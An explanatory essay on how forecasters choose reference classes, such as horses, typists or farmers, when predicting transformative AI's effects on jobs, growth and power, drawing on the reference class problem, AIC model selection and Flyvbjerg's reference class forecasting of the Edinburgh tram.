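# Horses, typists and farmers: choosing reference classes for forecasts about transformative AI

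## Three past displacements and the question they are used to answer

Forecasts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will affect work, growth and political power rely heavily on comparisons with earlier machines, because nobody has yet seen the full effects of advanced AI. The workers most often cited in these arguments are horses, typists and farmers. All three faced labor-saving technology, but they fared so differently afterwards that a writer can find a precedent for almost any forecast by choosing among them.

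In 1900 the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules. By 1960, after engines had taken over hauling in cities and on farms, it had three million horses, according to *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 essay by the MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee.

Typing was one of many office and administrative support jobs, which together employed 12.7 percent of American workers at their peak in 1980. According to Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, the personal computer helped cut that share to 6.8 percent by 2022, while managerial, professional and technical jobs grew about as fast as clerical work shrank.

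Quartz (2026), using figures from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, reports that about 41 percent of the American workforce farmed in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Those who left farming found work in factories and services, and their children and grandchildren often took jobs that nobody had heard of when tractors were new.

Forecasters still use all three histories. The economist Wassily Leontief compared people to horses in 1983 and concluded that humans would likewise lose their place as the most important factor of production. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, made a similar forecast in November 2026, when he told an interviewer that human employment would simply go away. The newsletter writer Polemic Paine (2026), in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, responded with the example of farmers. About nine in ten working Americans farmed in 1790,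 and they would have expected mass idleness if someone had told them about the tractor and the combine. Forked Lightning's history of the office leads to a more limited forecast, that AI will eventually eliminate jobs such as administrative assistant and financial clerk, perhaps over half a century, but may well spare the people who analyze information and decide what to do with it.

### Reference classes, base rates and analogies

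A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar to the current one and uses to predict its outcome. If *k* of the *n* cases in the class had a given outcome, the base rate of that outcome is *k*/*n*.

*Superforecasting*, as cited in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), gives the example of guessing whether the Renzetti family owns a pet. Even with a good deal of information about the family, a skilled forecaster starts with the share of American households that own a pet, about 62 percent. American households are the reference class and 62 percent is the base rate. The forecaster then adjusts that figure up or down using details about the Renzettis, such as a small apartment or a child with allergies.

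The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the starting figure the outside view, a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past cases that ignores most details of the present one. The inside view is a forecast based on a model of how the present case works. People tend to take the inside view because details make a better story. The Econlib blogger thinks most people would forecast better from base rates alone, and cites an unbeaten record of public bets on questions such as whether the party out of power would win back a branch of the federal government. But elections happen every two years and recessions every decade or so, so past cases provide a base rate.

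The collapse of a whole kind of labor does not recur regularly. A reference class containing only the horse gives a base rate of one in one. Adding the typist and the farmer lowers it to one in three, and neither fraction is much use for forecasting.

Most people who bring up horses are therefore arguing by analogy. They reason from structure shared with one or a few past cases, not from a frequency. Horses lost their work because engines came to do nearly everything horses did, at lower cost. AI may come to do nearly everything people do, at lower cost, so people may lose their work too. An opponent can dispute this account of why horses lost their work, or deny that people stand to AI as horses stood to engines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mostly make the second objection. They argue that customers want some things specifically from other people, such as a coach's encouragement or the welcome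 at a favorite bar, whereas demand for transport grew enormously over the past century without helping horses.

The outside view is reassuring if the reference class includes only human workers. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) finds no case in which a new technology spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. A class that also includes working animals does contain lasting, large-scale displacement. AI fits both classes, but they give different base rates, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

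These forecasts also concern AI that goes beyond the systems now on sale. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, built its AI program around a similar definition, but found that most people who encountered it imagined much smaller changes. To correct this, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

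Some economists define the term more strictly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves it for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Much of the argument about horses depends on which definition a forecaster uses. Under the stricter one, machines can replace people in every use, so anyone who expects such AI has already accepted much of Leontief's comparison. Under the looser one, AI could remake the world as steam did and still leave people plenty to do. Employment grew during the industrial revolution. The Economist puts the number of Britons in work at 4.5 million in 1760 and 12 million in 1860, though the population was also growing fast.

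### A kind of labor, an occupation and a sector

Horses, typists and farmers are examples of different things, and some of the disagreement over AI comes from treating them as alike.

The horse represents a whole kind of labor, animal muscle, which was used throughout the economy. Horses had lost particular jobs well before 1900. Railroads replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900 because other uses for them were growing faster. An observer in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that machines always end up creating more work for horses. After that, cars and tractors replaced horses on both roads and farms, and there was no other work for them to move into.

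Typing is one of many ways to earn a living. When an occupation shrinks, the people in it may suffer badly, but the next generation can train for something else. For example, AT&T rapidly adopted mechanical switching between 1910 and 1940, and the young women who might have become telephone operators found other jobs, especially as typists and secretaries. Operator jobs still took a long time to disappear. The United States had 350,000 switchboard operators in 1950, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

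Farming is a sector, a branch of the economy with many occupations. A sector can lose nearly all its workers and still produce more than ever, as American agriculture did, provided the rest of the economy has a use for the people who leave. The decline can also be slow, as in England, where agriculture's share of the labor force has been falling since the sixteenth century without any sudden collapse.

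Whether an occupation will vanish and whether human labor will lose its value are different questions, and answering one settles very little about the other. Occupations often vanish while wages are rising. By 1900 there were so few village blacksmiths that the American census no longer gave them their own category, yet nobody takes this as a sign that human work was losing its value. Human labor could also lose much of its value while every occupation survived, if people kept their jobs but accepted lower and lower pay to compete with machines. A count of vanished occupations would not show this loss.

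The Economist is right that mass unemployment from AI would be unprecedented for people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee are right that a kind of labor has collapsed before, after decades in which it had seemed immune to machines. These claims are compatible because the first is about people and the second is about a kind of labor. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI will remove a few uses for human work or nearly all of them.

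The task is a smaller unit still. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) forecasts that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. The Conversable Economist, who has run an academic journal since the late 1980s, writes that the internet changed much of the daily work, such as by removing the need to walk to the library to look up a cited article, but that the job survived and probably improved.

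The time horizon matters as well. In March 2026 the journalist Annie Lowrey asked readers of *The Atlantic* whether they were coal or a horse. Better steam engines ruined the market for horses, but they made coal more useful, and the world burned far more of it. The economist DeLong takes up her question in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*. He expects software engineers, analysts and some doctors to resemble coal in the short to medium run, because AI makes them more productive and widens the range of work they can do. Over longer periods, any given bundle of tasks may be displaced as horses were, and much farm and clerical work already has been. People who disagree about whether programmers are coal or horses may therefore have different time horizons in mind.

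### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The strongest models now match human experts on many computer tasks, but they do not yet reliably do a whole job. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the newest, met the standard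 Epoch sets for its employees.

### The three forecasts at issue

The question is most often about jobs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the country to add 5.2 million jobs between 2024 and 2034, a rise of 3 percent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes three scenarios that help explain the gap between these forecasts. AI might remain a tool that people use, fully automate some essential tasks, or automate all of them. The typewriter was a tool, and the number of typists grew as it spread. Farm machinery looks more like the second scenario. Only full automation would put people in the horse's position, and even then cognitive work may be automated some time before manual work.

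Takeoff speed is how fast AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or how fast economic growth then accelerates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to steer a robot through simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. People cite past displacements in this dispute as evidence that economies absorb new machines slowly. Farming took generations to shed its workers, and even horses, the most completely displaced of the three, took about half a century to replace. The economist Robert Gordon found that since 1300 output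 per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5 percent a year. Kokotajlo's forecast requires a change with no precedent in that record.

The third forecast is about power, meaning who would own the machines and who could make demands of the owners. Here forecasters usually contrast people with horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can own capital, vote and revolt, and horses could do none of these. Alaskans voted by two to one to create a fund that now pays each eligible resident a yearly share of the state's oil money ($1,884 in 2014), and a similar dividend on robots is easy enough to imagine. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit that very uneven ownership weakens this reassurance. The economist Thomas Piketty, whom they cite, finds that the poorer half of every known society has held next to nothing, generally little more than 5 percent of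 total wealth. Most people would then have to rely on the vote and the threat of revolt, and forecasters disagree sharply about how much power either would still give them once nobody needed their work.

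## Rules for choosing a reference class, and where they fail

Some people forecast the effects of AI from what happened to horses, and others from what happened to farmers. Both groups have real precedents but disagree about which ones count, a question much older than the debate over AI.

The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that every person or event has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty die at one rate and consumptives at another, and Smith is in both groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that a probability is a kind of frequency, later named this the problem of the reference class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define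 it more exactly as the problem that arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also affects most accounts of probability that don't equate it with frequency. The classical account counts equally possible outcomes, but someone has to decide which set of possibilities to count. On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, but any event is an instance of many kinds of set-up. On the logical account, a probability is how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, which depends on the evidence one includes.

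Subjectivists treat a probability as a degree of belief. If they also require beliefs to follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Subjectivists who require only that beliefs obey the rules of probability avoid this problem, but they must accept any consistent set of numbers, so their theory doesn't help a forecaster choose one. Hájek proposed treating every probability as conditional. Smith then has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he is consumptive, but no chance that is independent of any such condition. That may clarify what the numbers mean, but an insurer still has to act on one of them.

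The same argument has arisen in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed reading probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient, partly to avoid the reference class problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this misidentifies the problem, which is to decide which objective considerations should bear on the judgment. The reply applies equally to a forecaster who calls a 20 percent chance of mass unemployment a personal degree of belief, because the forecaster still has to decide how much weight, if any, to give the example of horses.

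### Alfred at the rodeo

Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with Renée Bolinger's version of a puzzle that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1977. A thousand people attended a rodeo, and only ten paid. Ten of the thousand are Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid. Three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred attended, and is both a Canadian and a former scout. What is the chance that he did not pay?

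The frequency is 99 percent among all attendees, 10 percent among scouts and 33 percent among Canadians. All three figures are correct, and Alfred belongs to all three classes. The class that fits him best, Canadian scouts, has no other members.

In this version, the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. If twenty people had paid, the counts would not settle whether he did, and it would be as hard as before to choose between the figures of 98, 10 and 33 percent. Solving the puzzle takes extra information about how the classes overlap, which a rule for picking one of the three percentages would not have supplied.

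### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled." Roth and Tolbert describe a life insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way, but using all past customers would ignore what the insurer knows about her. Under Reichenbach's rule, the insurer would narrow the class as far as it could while keeping enough data for a reliable estimate.

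Hájek objected that reliability is a matter of degree, so the rule does not say where to stop. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), the mathematician James Franklin gives the example of a surveillance video that shows 18 of 20 cars running a red light, which suggests a 90 percent chance that the defendant's car did so too. With so few cars, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent. Whether that is reliable enough depends on how the court will use it. If horses, typists and farmers make up the class, the record is one collapse in three cases, and the same calculation gives an interval from about 6 to 79 percent, which excludes hardly any forecast of AI's effect on work.

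Hájek's other objection was that there may be no single narrowest class. Scouts and Canadians at the rodeo overlap, and neither group contains the other. Reichenbach had seen this problem and advised collecting more cases from the overlap. An insurer can often do that by waiting for more customers, but nobody can collect more examples of human workers facing machines that do nearly everything. Reichenbach also accepted that under his rule the probability of a single case depends on what we know, so two insurers with different files could give John Smith different chances of reaching sixty-one without either having made a mistake.

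Franklin thinks the rule is right if it also forbids narrowing a class by an irrelevant attribute. The difficulty is then deciding which attributes are relevant.

### The homogeneous class

In a 1977 article, the philosopher Wesley Salmon defined an objectively homogeneous class as one that nobody can divide further in a way that changes the frequency of the outcome. Splitting tosses of a fair coin by day of the week or by which hand tossed the coin, for example, leaves the share of heads at one half. Fifty-year-old men are not homogeneous with respect to early death, because splitting them into smokers and nonsmokers changes the rate. Salmon had to exclude divisions that use the outcome itself, since otherwise anyone could sort the tosses into heads and tails.

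This is an attractive definition of the right class, and it explains why the rodeo percentages are unsatisfactory. Attendees are not homogeneous, since scouts paid far more often than others. But the requirement covers every possible division, and Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite amount of data or computation can confirm it. Even a class of twenty people, ten of whom had some outcome, can be divided into two groups in more than 500,000 ways. In over four-fifths of these, the two groups have different rates of the outcome. Almost all of those differences are meaningless, and we cannot tell from the data alone which ones are meaningful.

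Forecasters also cannot learn from the historical record whether a feature matters if that feature has never varied. Before 1900, machines had never displaced horses from roads and farms at the same time, so no way of dividing the nineteenth-century record could have shown that the combination would matter.

### Choosing a class as choosing a model

Lawyers face a reference class problem much like the one in arguments about AI. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To keep her background risk low, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant prefers to compare her with smokers or women who take hormone supplements, groups she also belongs to. All of these classes are plausible, and the jury has to choose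 among them. Forecasters call it reference class tennis when each side answers the other's class with one that favors its own conclusion.

Cheng borrows a solution from statistics. A straight line fitted to scattered points may miss a real bend, while a very flexible curve follows random variation in the data and predicts new points badly. A reference class that is too broad is like the straight line, and one that is too narrow is like the flexible curve. Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity, and Cheng argues, at greater length in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), that courts can use them to compare classes.

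The best known formula is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities that the researcher estimates from the data, and *L* is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data actually observed. A lower AIC is better. The 2*k* corrects for the fact that a model looks better on the data used to fit it than it will on new data (Burnham and Anderson 2004, *Multimodel Inference*). The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that ln *L* overstates the expected fit by approximately *k*, so he subtracted *k* and then multiplied the result by −2 for historical reasons. Only differences in AIC between models are meaningful. By Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, a model within 2 points of the best has substantial support and one more than 10 points behind has essentially none.

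The method works quite well in the rodeo case. Each proposed class is a model of who pays. One gives every attendee the same chance of paying, another gives Canadians a different chance from everyone else, and a third does the same for scouts.

| Grouping of attendees | *k* | ln *L* | AIC | Chance that Alfred did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1 | −56.0 | 114.0 | 99% |
| Canadians and others | 2 | −48.5 | 101.0 | 33% |
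| Scouts and others | 2 | −11.1 | 26.3 | 10% |

Separating scouts from the rest scores about 75 points better, so a jury following Cheng would use the 10 percent. The comparison covers only the classes that someone has proposed. Cheng acknowledges this and thinks it is enough for a trial, where the jury only has to decide which side's class is better. Forecasters aren't limited to two sides' classes, and someone can propose a new one after the comparison.

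### Why model selection cannot settle three cases

The same comparison can be run on the argument about AI, though with three histories instead of the rodeo's thousand attendees. If horses, typists and farmers form one class with a single rate of lasting collapse, *k* is 1 and the AIC is 5.8. If horses form a class of their own, the fit is perfect, *k* is 2 and the AIC is 4.0. The gap of 1.8 leaves both models with substantial support.

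Even that comparison is worth little, because AIC is a large-sample approximation. For small samples Burnham and Anderson recommend a corrected version, which adds

2*k*(*k* + 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

where *n* is the number of cases. They advise using it unless *n* is more than about 40 times *k*, which for two estimated quantities means more than 80 cases. With three cases and two quantities the numerator is 12 and the denominator is zero, so the corrected score does not exist. With four cases the correction would be 12 points, larger than the gap that normally rules a model out. It falls below 2 points only at ten cases.

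*Correcting the corrected AIC* explains that the statisticians Hurvich and Tsai derived this correction for normally distributed data, assuming that one of the candidate models is true. It therefore suits a numerical outcome, such as the percentage of jobs lost, better than a yes-or-no one. But switching to percentages makes the problem worse, because Burnham and Anderson count the variance of the data as an estimated quantity. Even the simplest model, which puts all three histories in one class, then needs two numbers, an average loss and a variance, and the formula divides by zero. Splitting off the horse raises *k* to 3 and makes the correction −24, which nonsensically gives a large bonus for complexity.

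A better formula would not help much, because too many explanations fit the three cases equally well. Horses differ from typists and farmers in being animals, having four legs, having no vote, being unable to retrain, and having faced engines that could do nearly all their work. Each of these differences perfectly separates the one collapse from the two recoveries, and each gives the same AIC, but only some of them matter for AI. Burnham and Anderson, who regard most large searches through models as unreasonable, insist that a proper analysis cannot rest on "just the numbers."

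### Finding the relevant features

In his reply to Cheng, Franklin considers AIC respectable but doubts its foundations, particularly in fields such as economics, where there is little reason to expect simple relationships. Some successful curve-fitting methods use many parameters and work by keeping the curve smooth. He therefore recommends statistical feature selection, which looks for the features of a case that carry information about the outcome. The number of bathrooms is relevant to a house's price if, on average, houses with more bathrooms sell for different prices. A feature can be dropped if another already supplies the same information. The correct reference class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features.

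In a case that both Cheng and Franklin discuss, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried undetected through Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips. It used the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers at that airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but no one thought toll collectors were the right comparison. Franklin notes that this judgment came from prior knowledge, not from a measured correlation. He accepts this, provided that experts or opposing counsel can challenge the knowledge as they would any other evidence.

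Choosing a reference class is hard when the class that shares all the relevant features is tiny or empty. Franklin takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Barker. Jones is a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose that 99 percent of Texans are millionaires and 1 percent of philosophers are, and that nobody has figures on Texan philosophers. If the two rates were close, it would not matter which one we used to estimate the chance that Jones is a millionaire. But they are far apart, and Franklin writes that the problem "unfortunately is unsolved." We can only argue about whether being Texan or being a philosopher has more to do with wealth.

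Forecasts of transformative AI have the same structure. Suppose AI becomes a general substitute, a technology that can replace a worker in nearly every use, including the uses the worker could move to. Workers would then share one feature with horses, which faced a general substitute, and another with typists and farmers, who were human. Both features look relevant, and no past case combines them. Citing only horses or only farmers is like relying on one of Jones's two percentages, and with only three cases, forecasters cannot measure which feature matters more. They have to argue from causes, by asking what it was about engines, or about human workers, that produced each result.

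### Many predictions and a single one

Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem largely goes away when a forecaster has many cases to predict. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission. Both are accurate on average and pass every check the hospital has run, but they give quite different estimates for many patients. Roth and Tolbert's result suggests that the hospital doesn't have to choose between them arbitrarily.

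When two risk models disagree, a hospital can check them against the patients on whom they differ. Suppose that for 600 patients, model A gives an average risk of coming back of 30 percent and model B gives 50 percent. The hospital counts how many came back. If 48 percent did, A is wrong about this group by 18 points. If 40 percent did, both models are wrong by 10. No result could be close to both predictions, so at least one model must be wrong about the group. The hospital then shifts the faulty model's figures for that group to match what happened, which lowers the model's average squared error, and looks for another group on which the two still disagree.

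Each correction lowers the error by at least a minimum amount, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the process must eventually stop, with the models nearly agreeing on nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert estimate that two reasonably good models would come within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 percent of cases after about 800 rounds, using about 34,000 records. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) presents the first working version and reports tests on five public datasets, on subjects such as criminal reoffending and credit risk. Pairs of models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions became almost identical.

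The method needs a group large enough to have a meaningful average. For a single patient, one model may give a 30 percent chance of return and the other 50 percent, but whether the patient returns cannot refute either figure. Roth and Tolbert state that their result does not solve the reference class problem for individuals.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, draws the more radical conclusion that every probability, even one for a die, is the output of a method that keeps a few features of a situation and ignores the rest. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, presumably from figures on women with the same genetic mutation, and other doctors could reasonably have used another category. Höltgen does not think any one category is the correct one. Probabilities are useful when they are calibrated over a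 set of events, meaning that they add up to the number of events that occur. If a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance to each of 100 events, about 60 should happen.

Calibration is a poor test of a single forecast. One event either happens or doesn't, so only a correct forecast of 0 or 100 percent can pass. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent. Both forecasts will fail this test whatever happens.

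### Hundreds of occupations and one human workforce

Forecasting what will happen to particular occupations is a different kind of problem from forecasting what will happen to human labor as a whole. Statistical agencies track hundreds of occupations, and earlier machines shrank some while others grew. Two economists with rival models of which jobs technology eliminates can therefore test them on the occupations where the models disagree, and at least one model will have to change. The choice of reference class then depends partly on evidence.

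Roth and Tolbert's formula leaves out constant factors, but taken at face value it implies that even 500 occupations would only bring two models to within about 17 percentage points of each other, on about 83 percent of occupations. That is enough to discredit a badly wrong model but not to separate two good ones. Counting each occupation once per decade would add data, but a clerk's job in 1960 and the same job in 1970 are hardly independent cases. The result also assumes that future cases are statistically similar to past ones. A model that correctly sorted occupations in the era of the telephone switch and the personal computer might sort them badly if AI takes over a different mix of tasks.

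Human labor as a whole is a single case, and its outcome is not yet known. Widening the class to every kind of labor that has faced a general substitute adds horses and very little else. Mules also lost their work, but to the same engines in the same decades, so they barely count as separate evidence. If one forecaster expects people to lose their work as horses did and another does not, there is no set of cases on which they disagree that could be used to test them against each other.

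A forecaster could still be judged by their record on other questions, as in experiments on forecasting accuracy. That record is some evidence of skill, but weaker evidence here than it would be elsewhere. Höltgen notes that calibration over a set of events helps a person who cares about each of them equally, because it gives the number that will occur but not which ones. Someone who is right about nine elections and wrong about the end of most paid work has a good score despite missing the forecast that mattered most.

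## How well forecasts from past cases have done

Researchers have mostly tested forecasts from past cases on recurring events, such as railway projects, film releases and disputes between two parties. Forecasters of AI often rely on the good reputation the method earned in these tests, although the event they want to predict has never happened.

### Kahneman's textbook

About fifty years ago, Kahneman was writing a high school textbook on judgment and decision making with a group at Hebrew University. In a 2023 interview quoted by the Conversable Economist, he said he asked each member to write down when the group would hand the finished book to the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years,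 and he rated this group slightly below average. According to Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the group carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the book.

The expert knew these figures when he wrote down his own estimate, but he did not use them. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky came to think that ignoring such evidence was perhaps the largest source of error in forecasting. In 1979 they proposed that forecasters correct for this by moving their best guess toward the average of the class and widening their range of uncertainty toward the range of outcomes in the class.

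Even a small prompt to consider past results can improve a forecast. Students entering a college expected, on average, to do better than 84 percent of their peers. Researchers first asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores. That group's average rating was 20 percent lower, but still too high.

### Railways and the Edinburgh tram

Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned this advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of completed projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project, and records how far each one went over budget. The forecaster then places the new project in the resulting distribution of overruns and raises its budget to match.

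Flyvbjerg's data show that cost forecasts for transport projects are persistently too low. After adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than planned, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent and roads 20.4 percent. If poor data or weak models had caused these errors, overruns and savings would have roughly cancelled out and forecasts would have improved over the 70 years that the records cover, but neither happened. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding.

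The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Its rail class held 46 completed projects (Flyvbjerg and Budzier 2018, *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*). Cost overruns were at most 40 percent for half of them, 57 percent for four-fifths and 68 percent for nine-tenths. A promoter willing to accept a one-in-five risk of overspending would therefore add 57 percent to the estimated cost.

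The first use came that October, when the consultancy Ove Arup reviewed plans for Line 2 of a new tram network in Edinburgh. The base cost was £255 million, and the promoters had added a quarter for contingencies and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. Arup multiplied the base cost by 1.4 to get £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and by 1.57 to get £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Arup thought both figures were probably too low, because the department meant its percentage increases for projects at a later stage of planning.

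Nobody can check these figures directly, because the line that opened in 2014 was a shortened version of a later scheme. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* gives the original budget as £545 million for a line from the airport to Newhaven. The line opened only as far as York Place, almost three years late, at a reported cost of £776.7 million. According to the official statement in The Edinburgh Reporter's *Live breaking news Edinburgh tram inquiry report published today* (2023), this was too low, and the best estimate was £835.7 million.

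Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52 percent after inflation, which lies between the 50th and 80th percentiles for the department's rail projects. Using the inquiry's higher estimate raises it to roughly 64 percent, still below the 90th percentile, though a full-length line would have cost more. The promoters' forecast was much worse. Their staff listed the risks, judged the likelihood and cost of each, and ran a simulation. In 2007 they settled on a total of £498 million, including a 15 percent allowance for risk that they thought had a 90 percent chance of being enough.

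The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21* also examines how the promoters chose a reference class. In 2005 they classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a class of three road projects that called for adding 44 percent to the base cost. Rail would have required 57 percent and non-standard civil engineering 66 percent. The available funding exceeded the base cost by 54 percent, so the tram looked affordable only as standard civil engineering. The promoters' risk manager told the inquiry that the 66 percent figure "would just compromise the deliverability of the system." The promoters later cut the allowance to 24 percent, arguing that they were managing risk well, and left it out of the final business case.

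Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend using statistics to choose a reference class, which needs at least 20 to 30 projects to begin with. Their database has 63 light rail projects, but the overruns on these are statistically similar to those on other railways, so restricting the class to light rail would discard useful information. Three histories of displaced workers are too few for this kind of test.

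There is very strong evidence that ordinary cost forecasts are biased, but less evidence on how much reference class forecasting improves them. Much of the latter comes from Flyvbjerg, who developed the procedure and was the inquiry's expert witness. None of the several hundred transport forecasts he reviewed was a reference class forecast, so he could not compare the two methods. Reference classes also go out of date. In newer rail data, the overrun is lower than in the 2004 class at the 40 percent mark and higher at the 80 percent mark.

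### Experts who list their analogies

For the many questions that have no database of 46 finished projects, Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007) proposed a more disciplined way to use analogies. Experts list as many similar past cases as they can, rate how similar each one is, and say which possible outcome of the present case its outcome matches. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers, so the experts cannot bias that last step.

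Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on decisions in eight conflicts. Experts relying on unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, while those using structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration between experts did not improve accuracy.

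*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green 2003), an earlier account, reports similar results and gives the number of forecasts behind them. Experts using structured analogies were correct in 45 percent of 60 forecasts, and experts using unaided judgment were correct in about a third of 96. If the two methods were equally accurate and every forecast were independent, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in seven. The forecasts covered only eight conflicts, so they were not really independent, and the advantage of structured analogies is plausible but far from certain.

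The most accurate method in Green's study was role-playing, which did not use past cases. Students played the parties to each conflict, and their decisions matched the real ones 62 percent of the time. Twenty-one game theorists did no better than the unaided experts. Role-playing suits a dispute between a few parties with known interests, but it is hard to see how students could act out the effect of AI on a whole labor market.

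Someone who cites only horses, or only farmers, is therefore using analogy roughly as Green and Armstrong warn against. Citing all three cases would be better, but the 60 percent figure also depended on direct experience, and no forecaster today has direct experience of working with horses around 1910.

### Weighting cases by similarity

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) studied private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them later at a profit. Forming a larger reference class of analogies worked better than relying on a few deals the investor already knew.

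In a second test, the researchers forecast film revenues with similarity-based forecasting, a new technique that combines elements of reference class forecasting with reasoning from individual cases. It did better than regression models, which estimate the average effect of each measured feature on revenue.

The simplest form of similarity weighting is an average in which closer cases count for more:

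forecast = (*s*₁*y*₁ + *s*₂*y*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

Here *y* is the outcome of each past case and *s* is its similarity to the present one. A badly judged *s* for one case hardly matters with hundreds of films, but it can decide the answer with only three cases. Suppose *y* is 1 for a lasting collapse and 0 otherwise, so that only horses score 1. A forecaster who rates horses 8 out of 10 for similarity to workers facing AI, and typists and farmers 3 each, gets a 57 percent chance of collapse. One who gives horses 2 and the others 8 each gets 11 percent. Each percentage only reflects how similar the forecaster thinks horses are to those workers, compared with typists and farmers.

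### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

Tournaments test forecasters on many questions at once, usually about politics and economics over the next few months. In a four-year series sponsored by the US intelligence community, Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. The training taught people to look for comparison classes (another name for reference classes), but it also taught several other techniques, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

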